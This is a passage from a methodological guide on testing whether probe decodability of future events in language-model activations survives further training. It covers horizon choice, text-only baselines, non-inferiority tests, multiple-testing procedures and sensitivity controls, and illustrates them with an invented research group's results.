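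Researchers can train a separate probe for each horizon or a single probe for all of them. Jung and colleagues fitted a separate logistic regression for each horizon, layer and type of event. Xu and colleagues trained one small network per layer and gave it the distance as an extra input. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a decoder to predict the next ten moves of a language model in a grid maze, all at once. The decoder did not receive its earlier predictions as input, so it could not produce a plausible route just by continuing from its first predicted move.

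Using a separate probe for each horizon is safer for testing persistence. A shared probe can pool training data, but it also divides its capacity among the horizons, so a change at one horizon can alter the scores at others.

The layer should be the same at every horizon and in both arms, because choosing it separately for each point could inflate some scores by chance. For each model, Jung and colleagues set aside 100 validation stories and chose the layer with the best average score across horizons. In OLMo, this was layer 22 of 64.

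The probe's capacity also needs a limit, because a flexible probe may compute the future event itself instead of reading it from the representation. Arghal and colleagues compared decoders with one, two and four layers. They reasoned that a decoder solving the maze itself should improve with size, and found that the two-layer decoder did best overall. This is weak evidence that the decoders weren't solving the maze, because there were only 3,000 training examples and the largest decoder may have overfitted. A linear probe fitted the same way at every horizon avoids most of the problem.

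### How far ahead recent probes could read

All three studies found more information about the near future than the distant future, but they measured it on very different scales.

| Study | Target | Score | Short horizon | Longer horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, task-trained model | Each of the next eight tokens | How often the true token is in the probe's top five | Above 50% for the next two tokens | Lower, except on tasks with patterned text |
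| Arghal and colleagues | The next ten moves | How often the first N moves are all correct | 66.5% for one move | 7.3% for five moves |
| Jung and colleagues, OLMo | The type of a later event | Average precision above a constant guess | 0.229 for the next event | 0.074 for the fifth |

The 66.5% for the maze comes from activations read after the model had reasoned about its move, and the 7.3% comes from activations read before. Using the activations from before reasoning, the decoder predicted the first move correctly only 41.5% of the time. The decoder was more accurate with the activations from after reasoning for up to four moves, and with those from before reasoning for five or more. Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning makes the activations encode more about the next move and less about the longer route.

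The fall from 41.5% to 7.3% before reasoning is mostly a result of the scoring, which requires every move so far to be correct. Dividing 7.3 by 41.5 shows that when the first move was right, the next four were all right 18% of the time, or about 65% per move. Among routes that began correctly, the later moves were therefore no harder to decode than the first, though those routes may have been in easier mazes. The average route was 4.93 moves long, and the paper does not explain how it scored routes that ended before move N. A curve meant to show how information fades should plot each step's accuracy separately, using only cases where that step exists.

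### An objection to probe curves

In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) doubt that probes can measure a horizon at all. They trained a language model on sentences from an artificial grammar, then trained a separate two-layer probe for each distance ahead, using the model's activations to predict the token at that distance. These probes were clearly more accurate than chance only for the next token. Other probes, which predicted the model's later activations, had similar errors at every distance. Neither set gave a stable estimate of how far ahead the model's computation reached.

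The design may have caused part of the trouble. Each probe received the activations from every layer and every earlier position, typically about 400,000 numbers, and Ustaomeroglu and colleagues note that probing is difficult with such large inputs and targets. Jung and colleagues used one layer at one position, and their curves fell fairly smoothly over the first few events.

More generally, a probe's score depends on how variable its target is. Suppose X is a random number, Y₁ is always zero, and Y₂ equals X half the time and zero otherwise. A probe on X predicts Y₁ without error, although X carries no information about Y₁, but it makes errors on Y₂, even though X does carry information about Y₂. Similarly, a decodability curve can fall at longer horizons because distant events are more varied, even if the activations carry just as much information about them.

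Subtracting a baseline handles the extreme case, where a constant guess also predicts Y₁ perfectly and the probe's advantage is zero, but it does not make every horizon comparable. A persistence test, however, compares two arms at the same horizon. If both arms have the same target, the target's variability affects them equally, so the objection is much stronger against claims about the shape of one curve than against claims about the gap between two curves.

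Ustaomeroglu and colleagues propose a measure that needs no probe. They train one network to compress all the activations from the text so far into one of 256 codes, and another to compress a later final-layer activation into one of 64. They then count how often each pair of codes, a and b, occurs together and calculate the mutual information:

I = Σ p(a, b) × log [p(a, b) / (p(a) × p(b))]

This measure is zero if the codes are independent, and it grows as one code becomes more informative about the other. Each result is divided by the largest in the same comparison. On the grammar, the measure fell to about a fifth of its initial value within ten tokens. On a task that required finding a path through a graph, it stayed high, and in the shorter version of that task it was higher for the second intermediate point than for the first.

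They use the measure only for trends within one setting. It would be a poor test of persistence because, if further training halved the mutual information at every horizon, dividing by the new maximum would produce the same curve. Compression to 256 codes may also discard the property the researcher cares about.

### Baselines that change with the horizon

Some scores have a chance level that varies with the task or the data. When the task is to guess N moves from four options each, random guessing succeeds 0.25^N of the time, which is 25% for one move and 0.1% for five. Average precision, the score used in the story study, is higher when a probe ranks true cases near the top, and a constant guess scores the proportion of true cases. Events that changed a relationship were rarer in the stories by Qwen than in those by OLMo, so a constant guess scored 0.19 for Qwen and 0.37 for OLMo. The probes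 scored 0.40 and 0.68, but much of that gap reflects the difference in baselines. Baselines can also differ between horizons if some types of event cluster near the end of a story. AUC avoids this problem because its chance level is always 0.5.

The text alone may also be enough to predict what the model will do later, and no choice of score fixes this. Xu and colleagues found their longest horizons on tasks where the model worked through digits or graph edges in a fixed pattern, and a classifier that saw only the text might do as well on those tasks. They also found that early activations predicted the length of the model's reasoning on some tasks, but they explain that this length was roughly proportional to the length of the question.

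The remedy is to fit a text-only classifier at every horizon. Jung and colleagues truncated each text at the character where they had read the activation, embedded it with a separate model, and fitted the same kind of classifier as for the activations. Six events ahead, the probe on the model Gemma beat a constant guess by 0.104 but scored 0.043 less than the better of the two main text classifiers. If the constant guess had been the only comparison, this result would have looked like clear evidence that the activations provide information the text does not.

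A text-only classifier can also be too powerful. Activations are computed from the text, so a classifier of unlimited complexity could match any probe by using the text alone. In the maze study, the whole grid was in the prompt, and a standard search algorithm could find the shortest route without a language model. The baseline should be the strongest text-only classifier that is about as simple as the probe and is trained on the same examples.

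*How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (2026) used a narrower control. It tested whether a model about to write "a" or "an" already has information about the word after it. In late layers, the probe's top five predictions included that word up to about 90% of the time, far more often than they included random tokens at the same distance. This shows that tokens two places ahead are not all equally easy to predict.

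Pochinkov and colleagues tried to reconstruct a model's next paragraph from its activations and scored the result by its similarity to the real paragraph. A model with no context set the floor at 0.20. The original model, given the full context and asked to write the paragraph again, set the ceiling at 0.82. A model given the first five tokens of the real paragraph scored 0.50. The two decoders scored 0.43 and 0.55, so the better one covered 56% of the distance from floor to ceiling. The ceiling is below 1 because the model samples its words partly at random. These random choices accumulate with distance, so decodability may fall at longer horizons because the later text is still undecided, even if the activations have lost no information.

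### Texts that end too soon

A position near the end of a text has no event eight steps later, so long horizons use fewer positions and only the longer texts. In the story study, OLMo's test set changed like this:

| Events ahead | Stories | Positions | Gain over a constant guess | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 825 | 0.229 | 0.203 to 0.256 |
| 4 | 100 | 525 | 0.094 | 0.064 to 0.129 |
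| 8 | 66 | 156 | 0.040 | −0.001 to 0.111 |
| 11 | 12 | 23 | 0.045 | −0.006 to 0.198 |

For Qwen, the highest gain on the curve was 0.301, at 18 events ahead, and it came from six positions in five stories. Jung and colleagues warn that their curves do not show a sharp boundary beyond which the information disappears.

A researcher can keep the sample constant by using only positions that have an event at every horizon. For OLMo and a longest horizon of eight, this would leave 156 of the 825 positions, all fairly early in longer stories, so the claim would have to be limited to such positions. Collecting long enough texts from the start is better.

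Longer horizons also leave fewer training examples. A probe trained on fewer examples usually does worse, which makes the curve fall faster than the information does. Applying the same restriction to the training texts gives every probe the same number of examples.

### Many positions, few texts

The eleven million test activations from the off-the-shelf model studied by Xu and colleagues are not eleven million independent observations. They came from at most 5,530 problems, or about 2,000 per problem. Neighbouring positions share nearly all their text, and their targets overlap. For example, the ninth event in a story is the target at horizon 8 from the first event, horizon 4 from the fifth and horizon 1 from the eighth.

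If positions from one story appear in both the training and the test data, a probe can score well by recognising the story. Jung and colleagues therefore put all positions from a story in the same split. They also gave each story equal weight, however many events it had, and resampled whole stories to calculate the intervals.

This problem affects the invented group's main test less because the unit of analysis is the run. But the group still has to put each text entirely in either the training set or the test set, and for any claim beyond the test set, the sample size has to be the number of texts, not the number of positions. Overlapping targets also make the results at different horizons correlated, which matters when the group combines them into one verdict.

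### Giving both models the same text

If each model writes its own text, a before-and-after comparison also reflects differences in the text. Xu and colleagues found that their task-trained model's next few tokens were much easier to predict than the off-the-shelf model's. But the task-trained model wrote about 1,300 characters of reasoning per problem, often in a rigid pattern, while the off-the-shelf model wrote about 10,600, including asides in which it went back to check its count. The difference between the curves may come largely from these differences in the text.

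The researcher can feed the same complete text to both models. Sharing only the prompts is not enough, because the generated texts diverge after the first few words. In a standard language model, the activation at a position depends only on the weights and the tokens so far, so supplied text yields the same activations as it would if the model had written it. Both models then share the same positions, events and text-only baseline, and these cancel when the researcher subtracts one AUC from the other.

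The researcher still has to decide which arm's text to use. A model's activations may predict what it would write next better than what another model would write. If all the text comes from the control arm, the treated arm could score lower simply because it would have continued the text differently. One solution is to have every model read text from both arms, as in this invented example at horizon 4.

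| Mean AUC | Text by a control model | Text by a treated model |
|---|---|---|
| Control models reading | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Treated models reading | 0.73 | 0.68 |

If each model read only its own text, the apparent loss would be 0.06, well above the margin of 0.0335. When both models read the same text, the loss is 0.01, whichever model wrote it. The other 0.05 comes from the treated model writing text in which the event is harder to predict. If the loss were much larger on the control model's text than on the treated model's, the researcher should suspect a change in what the models would write rather than a loss of information.

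Forced text shows whether the activations anticipate events in a given text, but the treated model might never produce such a text. A researcher who wants to know how far ahead each model's activations anticipate events in its own writing has to use that writing. The baseline then no longer cancels, so the researcher should fit a text-only classifier for each arm and compare the advantages over that classifier instead of the AUCs. The invented group wants to know whether information survived, so it uses a fixed set of texts from a source outside both arms.

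### The last horizon worth testing

A decodability curve cannot provide evidence of persistence at horizons where it is close to its baseline, because there is almost no decodability above the baseline to lose. The group had this problem at horizon 8, where a margin wide enough to test with 12 runs per arm would allow most of the advantage over the baseline to disappear.

The same problem would arise in the story study only two events ahead. For OLMo, the 95% interval for the probe's advantage over the better text classifier was 0.061 to 0.115 at the next event. Taking 20% of the lower limit gives a margin of about 0.012. Two events ahead, the interval was −0.002 to 0.053, so the lower limit is negative and can't be used to calculate a margin.

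The group can find its last testable horizon by rearranging the earlier formula for the number of runs. With n runs per arm, a planned standard deviation τ and an allowance L for a small true loss, the smallest margin that a non-inferiority test can handle with 80% power is about

smallest testable margin = L + τ × √(12.4/n)

The table uses 12 runs per arm, an allowance of 0.010 and the cautious upper bounds on the pilot's standard deviations.

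| Horizon | Group's margin | Smallest testable margin | Worth testing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.058 | 0.025 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.050 | 0.028 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.0335 | 0.032 | Yes, just |
| 8 | 0.0067 | 0.040 | No |

With the same number of runs and the same variation between them, horizon 8 would be testable only if the lower limit on the advantage were about 0.20, six times its actual value.

The group should start at the shortest horizon and stop at the first one that fails this check, even if a longer one passes. Isolated passes are common when many horizons are noisy. In the story study, Qwen's probes were significantly better than a constant guess at horizons 1 to 7 and again at 9, and Mistral's at 1 to 4 and again at 6. A rule that allowed gaps would tend to pick up horizons that passed in the pilot by chance. The group must also apply the rule to the pilot data alone and register the result.

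The last testable horizon is a limit of the experiment rather than the model, and more runs or a less noisy probe might extend it. The group should therefore report horizon 8 as untested, without suggesting that the information there was absent or lost.

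## Testing a whole curve

The invented group has to combine its results from all the horizons into one verdict on the curve. The right way to do this depends on the claim.

| Claim | Procedure | Level of each test |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence at every horizon | All tests must pass | 0.05 |
| Persistence up to horizon h | Test in a registered order and stop at the first failure | 0.05 |
| Persistence at particular horizons | Holm's correction | Between 0.05/m and 0.05, for m horizons |
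| Persistence on average | One test of a summary | 0.05 |

The group has to register its choice. If it tried all four procedures and reported the most favourable result, it could make false claims more than 5% of the time.

### Persistence at every horizon

To claim that the loss is below the margin at every tested horizon, a researcher can run the non-inferiority test at each horizon at the ordinary 0.05 level and require all the tests to pass. No correction for multiple tests is necessary, because a false claim requires every test to pass. A correction is usually needed when passing any one test would be enough to make a claim.

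Fogarty and Small (2014), in *Equivalence testing for functional data*, give a short proof. If the claim is false, the true loss is at least as large as the margin at one or more horizons. Call one of them h₀. The researcher makes the false claim only if the test at h₀ passes along with the rest, so

Pr(all tests pass) ≤ Pr(the test at h₀ passes) ≤ 0.05

The proof holds regardless of how the results at different horizons are correlated. This helps with decodability curves, because every horizon uses the same runs and many of the same events.

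Statisticians call this an intersection-union test. The claim is that the loss is small at every horizon, which is an intersection of conditions, so the null hypothesis is a union, that the loss is too large at one or more horizons. Berger and Hsu (1996) used the idea in *Bioequivalence trials, intersection-union tests and equivalence confidence sets* to simplify and unify the testing of generic drugs. TOST is itself an intersection-union test with two parts.

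A researcher can't safely relax the 5% level for each test. Fogarty and Small suggest that a researcher could run each test at a level of 0.05^(1/20), or about 0.86, if a curve had 20 points with independent results. That would be safe only if the loss reached the margin at all 20 points. If it reached the margin at one point and the other 19 tests were almost certain to pass, the researcher would make a false claim about 86% of the time. Fogarty and Small use the same kind of case to show that the 5% bound is tight.

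Requiring every test to pass lowers power. Four independent tests with 80% power each will all pass only 0.8⁴, or 41%, of the time. For an 80% chance that all four pass, each would need about 95% power, which takes about 70% more runs. Correlation between horizons reduces this loss. If every pair of test statistics had a correlation of 0.5, all four tests would pass about 56% of the time.

Requiring all three tests to pass barely lowers the invented group's chance of success, because the tests have very unequal power. The group planned 12 runs per arm to give the horizon 4 test about 80% power, assuming a true loss of 0.010 and a cautious standard deviation. Under the same assumptions, the tests at horizons 1 and 2 each have more than 99% power, so the chance of passing all three is still about 80%. Adding horizon 8 would reduce that chance to 20% or less, because it cannot exceed the power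 of the weakest test.

*Multivariate Adjustments for Average Equivalence Testing* (Boulaguiem, Insolia and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that recovers some of the lost power when the claim is two-sided. With noisy data, TOST sometimes fails even if the true difference is zero, so if the difference equals the margin at one horizon, the chance that every test passes is below 5%. The method raises the level of each test until the overall error rate is 5%, taking the correlations into account.

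The invented group can't use this method because its claim is one-sided. Large gains at the other horizons could make the tests there almost certain to pass, and the overall error rate would then already be 5%.

### Persistence up to a horizon

The group registered a different procedure. It will test horizon 1, then 2, then 4, each at the 0.05 level, and stop at the first failure. It can then claim persistence at every horizon that passed. *Stepwise Confidence Intervals without Multiplicity Adjustment for Dose Response and Toxicity Studies* (Hsu and Berger, 1998) shows that this procedure needs no correction either.

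To see why, let h* be the first horizon in the registered order at which the true loss is at least the margin. Any claim about an earlier horizon is true, so the group can make a false claim only by reaching h* and passing the test there, which happens at most 5% of the time. If no such horizon exists, none of its claims can be false. The chance of any false claim is therefore at most 5%, again whatever the correlations.

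When the horizons have a natural order, this procedure is better than requiring every test to pass. If the tests at horizons 1, 2 and 4 all pass, both procedures support the same claim. If only the test at horizon 4 fails, this procedure still supports a claim of persistence at horizons 1 and 2, whereas requiring every test to pass allows no claim at all.

Hsu and Berger designed the method partly for toxicity studies, in which nobody should call a high dose safe unless every lower dose has passed. They applied it to data that FDA scientists had used to assess the safety of bovine growth hormone in milk. Each group of 20 rats had swallowed one of three doses of a related growth factor or received a control treatment. The control group's mean spleen weight was 147.6, and the dosed groups' means were 147.2, 149.6 and 147.1. The FDA scientists had relied partly on finding no significant differences.

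Hsu and Berger instead assumed a margin of 25, about a sixth of the control mean, and tested the doses from lowest to highest. The intervals for individual doses extended no more than about 20 from zero, so all three doses passed. Dunnett's method, a standard correction for comparing several groups with one control, widened the intervals to as much as 29 from zero, and no dose passed. The margin was only an illustration, but the example shows that an unnecessary correction can keep every dose from passing.

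With a fixed order, one failed test blocks every claim after it. If horizon 1 failed, the group could make no claim about horizon 4, however clear the result there. The order must not depend on the results. If the group sorted its horizons by p-value and then tested each at 0.05, it would have no protection against the extra false positives that come from testing several horizons.

The procedure also gives a confidence statement about how far persistence extends. If the group passes horizons 1, 2 and 4, it can say with 95% confidence that the first tested horizon where the loss is too large, if there is one, comes after horizon 4. In *Confidence limits for the onset and duration of treatment effect* (1999), Berger and Boos apply the intersection-union principle to a related problem with blood measurements. They bound when a curve first crosses a threshold and how long it stays above it, without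 modeling the correlation over time.

The group's result "up to horizon 4" applies only to the horizons it tested. Fogarty and Small warn that the tested points must be close enough together to catch any region where the two curves differ. The group has no data on horizon 3, so it should write "at horizons 1, 2 and 4" rather than "for up to four steps".

### Persistence at particular horizons

A fixed order is unsuitable if the loss might be large at short horizons and small at long ones. For example, training could change how a model represents its next step but leave its longer-range information intact. A researcher then has to treat each horizon as a separate claim to find out where the information survived.

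Tests that each support a separate claim need a correction for multiple testing. If the true loss equalled the margin at four horizons and the results were independent, at least one test would wrongly pass 1 − 0.95⁴, or 19%, of the time. Dette and Schumann (2023), in *Testing for equivalence of pre-trends in Difference-in-Differences estimation*, advise against running TOST separately in each time period because false positives accumulate. Their warning applies to separate claims, but not to a single claim that requires every test to pass.

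Holm's correction keeps the chance of any false claim at or below 5%. With m horizons, the researcher sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, up to 0.05 for the last. The researcher stops at the first p-value above its threshold and claims persistence only at the horizons that passed before it.

To see why this works, suppose the true loss is too large at k of the m horizons. If any of those k horizons wrongly pass, at most m − k horizons passed before the first of them, so its threshold is at most 0.05/k. The chance that a given one of the k horizons has a p-value that small is at most 0.05/k, so the chance that any of them does is at most k × 0.05/k = 0.05, again regardless of the correlations.

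The three procedures can lead to quite different claims from the same results, as these invented p-values from non-inferiority tests show.

| p-values at horizons 1, 2 and 4 | All must pass | Fixed order | Holm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03, 0.04, 0.01 | Persistence at 1, 2 and 4 | Persistence at 1, 2 and 4 | Persistence at 4 |
| 0.01, 0.03, 0.20 | No claim | Persistence at 1 and 2 | Persistence at 1 |
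| 0.20, 0.001, 0.002 | No claim | No claim | Persistence at 2 and 4 |

In the first row, Holm's correction supports the weakest claim because 0.03 is above its second threshold of 0.025. In the last row, only Holm's correction supports a claim, because it can skip horizon 1.

### Persistence on average

A researcher could avoid running several tests by averaging each run's AUC over the horizons and testing the average loss once. This can give good power, especially if the noise at different horizons is largely independent. It is suitable if someone will use the probe equally at all horizons and cares only about its overall performance.

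The average change can be small even when there is a large loss at one horizon or when gains and losses cancel out. Dette and Schumann discuss this problem for economists who want to show that two groups followed similar trends before a policy took effect. They consider three summaries of the differences between the groups: the average, the root mean square (the square root of the average squared difference) and the largest absolute difference. They recommend the average only when researchers can safely assume that the differences all have the same sign.

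The table shows what each summary would give for three invented patterns of loss at horizons 1, 2, 4 and 8.

| Losses | Average | Root mean square | Maximum size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0125, 0.0125, 0.0125, 0.0125 | 0.0125 | 0.0125 | 0.0125 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0.05 | 0.0125 | 0.025 | 0.05 |
| 0.04, 0, 0, −0.04 | 0 | 0.028 | 0.04 |

The first two patterns have the same average. But in the group's pilot, the probe's whole advantage at horizon 8 was 0.05. The second pattern would eliminate that advantage, while the first would leave most of the advantage at every horizon. The root mean square prevents gains from cancelling losses, but it still dilutes a large loss at one horizon. Boulaguiem and colleagues raise the same objection to the Mahalanobis distance, which also accounts for the correlations.

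The root mean square also counts gains as changes, so it doesn't suit a one-sided claim about loss. A persistence claim is usually about the whole curve rather than its average, so one of the other procedures is normally better.

### Curves with many horizons

Some studies measure decodability at dozens of closely spaced horizons, such as each of the next 25 tokens, and the all-must-pass rule still works for them. Fogarty and Small used it to compare a new device for measuring breathing with a spirometer, the standard instrument. Both devices recorded each of 453 breaths, from 16 people, at 25 time points. They set the narrowest margin in the middle of the breath, around maximum lung volume, because doctors rely most on those points.

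They estimated the uncertainty with a bootstrap that accounted for the variation between people. In each of 10,000 repetitions, they drew 16 people at random with replacement and then drew the variation in individual breaths, keeping each curve whole. The devices' average curves were equivalent at all 25 points, but the test did not establish that their variability was equivalent.

In a probing study, each run corresponds to a person. The researcher should resample whole runs, with all their horizons, because a run that scores unusually well at one horizon often does so at the next. Resampling each horizon separately would lose this correlation.

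With many horizons, the all-must-pass rule can miss a true claim. Even with 95% power at each horizon, 25 independent tests would pass together only 28% of the time, though neighbouring horizons are usually correlated, so the real figure would be higher. Dette and Kokot (2020), in *Efficient tests for bio-equivalence in functional data*, developed a more powerful alternative that tests the largest deviation directly. Adapted to a one-sided claim about loss, it has four steps:

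1. Subtract the margin from the observed loss at each horizon and record the largest result, T.
2. Find the horizons where the result is close to T.
3. Resample whole runs in each arm many times. Each time, record how far the resampled loss differs from the observed one at the horizons from step 2, and keep the largest value.
4. Claim persistence if T is below the 5th percentile of those largest values.

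The test gains power when the loss is about equally close to the margin at several horizons. If two independent horizons are tied in this way, the larger of their two noisy estimates tends to be high, so it is less likely than a single estimate to fall below the margin by chance. The test can therefore pass when the larger estimate is 0.76 standard errors below the margin, whereas the all-must-pass rule requires 1.645.

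In Dette and Kokot's simulations with 100 curves per group, their test was substantially more powerful than Fogarty and Small's when the difference was close to the margin over a stretch of the curve. The two tests had similar power when the difference was close to the margin at only one point.

This method may be unreliable in a probing study with a dozen runs per arm, because its mathematical guarantee applies to large samples. The result also depends on identifying the tied horizons correctly. If noise makes too many horizons look tied, the test becomes too lenient. With five or more independent horizons, it could pass when the largest observed loss was slightly above the margin. The researcher also has to choose a constant that determines how close counts as tied, which should be included in the registration.

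Another option is a simultaneous confidence band, a pair of curves that has a 95% chance of containing the entire true curve between them. Ordinary 95% intervals don't guarantee this because each covers only one point, as *Analysing kinematic data from recreational runners using functional data analysis* (2024) explains. To build a band, the researcher estimates how the noise at different horizons is correlated, simulates many noise curves with that correlation, and records the largest deviation in each, measured in standard errors. The 95th percentile of these deviations replaces the usual multiplier of 1.645 or 1.96. *Design-based causal inference for ROC curves* (2026) builds its bands from simulated noise this way.

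The multiplier for a one-sided band is 2.23 over four independent horizons and 2.87 over 25, instead of 1.645. A researcher who only wants to claim persistence at every horizon gains nothing from this extra width. Boulaguiem and colleagues cite an earlier finding that simultaneous confidence regions hardly ever have more power than the all-must-pass rule. A band is useful for describing a part of the curve chosen after seeing it, for example by writing that the loss was below 0.02 from horizon 5 to horizon 20.

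Some bands also rely on assumptions that decodability curves may not meet. *Uncertainty Quantification for Topological Treatment Effects* (2026) notes that one widely used type requires a sufficiently smooth curve and good estimates of its covariance. A decodability curve can jump between neighbouring tokens, as in Xu and colleagues' counting task, and 12 runs per arm are too few to estimate the correlations among 25 horizons well.

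A band must also describe the quantity the claim is about. *Beyond average warming* (2026) constructs a band that can test whether two average curves differ by a constant amount. If training on the new task lowered AUC by 0.10 at every horizon, the curves would pass that test despite the large loss.

For a study with many horizons and few runs, the all-must-pass rule or a fixed order is usually the best choice, because neither requires estimating the correlations. A researcher can reduce the loss of power by registering only the horizons that matter to the claim.

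### The invented group's results

The group trains its 12 new runs per arm and gets these results, which are invented for illustration. The standard deviation is pooled across the two arms, and the last column gives the p-value from an ordinary two-sided difference test.

| Horizon | Loss | Standard deviation | Upper limit on loss | Margin | Below margin? | p for a difference from zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
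| 1 | 0.008 | 0.010 | 0.015 | 0.058 | Yes | 0.06 |
| 2 | 0.012 | 0.013 | 0.021 | 0.050 | Yes | 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.010 | 0.016 | 0.021 | 0.0335 | Yes | 0.14 |
| 8 | 0.004 | 0.020 | 0.018 | 0.0067 | Not shown | 0.63 |

The two arms varied about equally, so the Welch test has about 22 degrees of freedom and t* is 1.717. At horizon 4, the upper limit is 0.010 + 1.717 × 0.016 × √(2/12) = 0.021.

The group tests horizon 1 first, then 2, then 4. Each upper limit is below its margin, so the group can claim persistence at all three horizons. The group registered horizon 8 as exploratory. If it had included horizon 8 at the end of the sequence, that test would have failed, but the claims about the first three horizons would have stood. If the group had instead required all four tests to pass, it could not have claimed persistence at any horizon.

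Anyone who read a significant difference as damage and a non-significant one as persistence would have got horizons 2 and 8 wrong. The group's margins allow a loss of up to 20% of the pilot advantage. At horizon 2 the loss is statistically significant, but the data rule out a loss of more than 0.021, about 8% of the pilot advantage. At horizon 8 the loss isn't significant, but it could plausibly be as large as 0.018, which is 36% of the pilot advantage.

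As the group had expected, horizon 8 had little chance of passing. Even an observed loss of zero would have given an upper limit of 0.014, about twice the margin. To pass, the treated arm needed to score at least 0.007 higher than the control arm.

With a margin of 0.05 at every horizon, all four tests would have passed, because no upper limit is above 0.021. But that margin allows nearly the whole advantage at horizon 8 to be lost. No method of combining the tests can correct for a margin that is too wide at one horizon.

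The group could also have reported persistence on average without mentioning that horizon 8 was unresolved. The mean loss over the four horizons is 0.0085, and its upper limit is at most 0.019 however the four estimates are correlated. That is below the average of the four margins, 0.037.

### Reporting the result

Knopov and Shvai recommend reporting the interval together with the margin, because readers can then see how much the verdict depends on the margin. The group could write its invented result like this:

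> We tested whether training on the new task, instead of neutral text, lowers the mean AUC of a refitted linear probe by less than a registered margin. Each margin is 20% of the lower 95% limit on the probe's advantage over a text-only classifier, estimated from six separate pilot runs. We trained 12 new runs per arm and tested horizons 1, 2 and 4 in that order, each at the one-sided 0.05 level, planning to stop at the first failure. Mean losses were 0.008, 0.012 and 0.010, with one-sided 95% upper limits of 0.015, 0.021 and 0.021, all below their margins of 0.058, 0.050 and 0.0335. Decodability therefore persisted within the registered margins at all three horizons, although the small loss at horizon 2 was statistically significant (95% interval 0.001 to 0.023). Horizon 8 was exploratory because our design had little power at its margin of 0.0067. The mean loss there was 0.004, with an upper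 limit of 0.018. This result is inconclusive because it establishes neither persistence nor a loss larger than the margin. All results apply to this training recipe, layer and set of prompts.

The report gives an upper limit even for horizon 8, where the group makes no claim, because readers may have other uses for it, as Koobs and Koning argue. Each limit has at most a 5% chance of being too low, but the chance that at least one of the four is too low could be as high as 20%. A reader who relies on all four at once can use one-sided 98.75% limits, which divide the 5% error rate equally among the four horizons. These limits are slightly higher, at about 0.018, 0.025, 0.026 and 0.024.

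Two shorter versions of the result at horizon 8 would be wrong.

The lack of a significant difference at horizon 8 does not show that the representation persists there. The data are also compatible with a loss of more than a third of the advantage, which is much more than the margin allows.

The data suggest that the representation has not disappeared at horizon 8, and the failed test is not evidence of a large loss. The observed loss is only 8% of the pilot advantage of 0.05, and the upper limit of 0.018 is far below the loss that would remove the advantage completely. Even if the true advantage were only 0.0335, the lower limit from the pilot, a loss of 0.018 would leave almost half of it.

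## Checking that the test could have detected a loss

The invented group's probes passed the non-inferiority test at horizons 1, 2 and 4. They would almost certainly also have passed if a software error had loaded control models in both arms, because the arms would then not have truly differed. A pass is evidence of persistence only if the experiment could have detected a loss. Drug researchers call this ability assay sensitivity. According to the FDA's *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001), non-inferiority shows that a new drug works, but only if the trial could distinguish effective treatments from less effective or ineffective ones.

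### How a blunt experiment passes

When a trial finds one drug better than another, the result also shows that the trial could detect a difference. *Through the looking glass* points out that a non-inferiority trial has no such internal check. An insensitive trial will probably fail to show superiority, but it may still show non-inferiority.

Noise between runs makes an equivalence test harder to pass, but flaws that shrink the measured difference make it easier, because they move the confidence interval towards zero. Adding runs can then make a false pass more likely.

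*Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* (Mo, Lim and colleagues, 2020) describes a flaw of this kind, in which patients take the other group's treatment. If 10% of patients do this, the chance of declaring an inferior drug non-inferior can rise from 2.5% to as much as 8–10%. Treated runs that accidentally skipped the new training would likewise raise a probing study's chance of wrongly concluding that a representation persists. Three such runs among 12 would cut the average loss by a quarter.

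### Four ways a probe can miss a loss

A loss is hard to detect when scores are already at their maximum. Mo and colleagues give the example of malaria trials in adults who often recover unaided, so that even an ineffective drug appears to work. Laubrock had a similar problem when testing whether probes for AI-written text still worked after post-training, the further training that turns a base model into an assistant. The test measured class separation, d′, which could not exceed 3.73 for a set of 238 textbook summaries. At the positions of the text itself, the probes reached their maximum d′ in 89% of the measurements on these summaries and in 67% of those on newspaper articles. Only a set of short chat messages, with d′ between 1.30 and 2.48, left much room to detect a loss. Researchers can avoid this problem by using the pilot to find test cases hard enough to keep the control arm's AUC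 well below 1.

The group excluded horizon 8 because its scores were too close to the baseline, but a badly fitted probe can produce scores that low even where the information is plentiful. Suppose the control arm's AUC is only 0.57, against a baseline of 0.55, because the probe had too few training examples. With a fixed margin of 0.05, the test could pass even if the whole 0.02 advantage over the baseline had disappeared. A margin set at 20% of the advantage would be 0.004 or less, and the group would notice that it had no usable test.

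A probe may also compute the property from the input. On the short chats, a classifier given only word frequencies reached a d′ of 1.73, compared with a median of 1.35 for Laubrock's probes at two-thirds of the network's depth. A probe on the average of the input embeddings, the vectors that represent the words before the network processes them, reached 1.48. A refitted probe could therefore keep its score on this task even if the model had stopped computing anything about authorship, as long as the activations still encoded the words.

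Wrong labels shrink every difference. If the classes are equally common and a share e of the test labels in each is wrong at random, then

measured AUC − 0.5 = (1 − 2e) × (true AUC − 0.5)

so a loss of AUC shrinks by the same factor, 1 − 2e. With 20% of labels wrong, a true loss of 0.06 becomes a measured loss of 0.036, and a test with a fixed margin of 0.05 will pass if there are enough runs. The invented group has some protection because it calculated its margins from scores on the same labels, so label noise would have shrunk the margins too. It should still check a sample of labels by hand and report the error rate.

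### Controls that can expose these problems

The most direct control is a model with a known loss, which must fail the test. The group could make one by adding random noise to the activations of extra control runs before fitting the probes. If the two classes have normal distributions with the same spherical covariance, adding noise with that covariance divides d′ by √2. At horizon 4, this would lower the AUC from 0.74 to about 0.675, a loss of nearly twice the margin. Real activations rarely fit these assumptions, so the group should use pilot runs to choose the amount of noise.

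Failing the test would prove little by itself, so the damaged runs should also meet the group's registered criterion for too large a loss, which is that the 95% interval lies entirely above the margin. With six damaged runs, the 12 control runs and the standard deviation of 0.016 from the group's results, the damaged runs should meet this criterion about 95% of the time at horizon 4.

The same control reveals a ceiling effect in the AUC. If d′ started at 5, dividing it by √2 would lower the AUC by only 0.006, so a test with a margin of 0.03 would pass a model that had lost 29% of its class separation. Other controls are needed to show whether the probe is merely detecting the words, because the noise in this control blurs the words as well.

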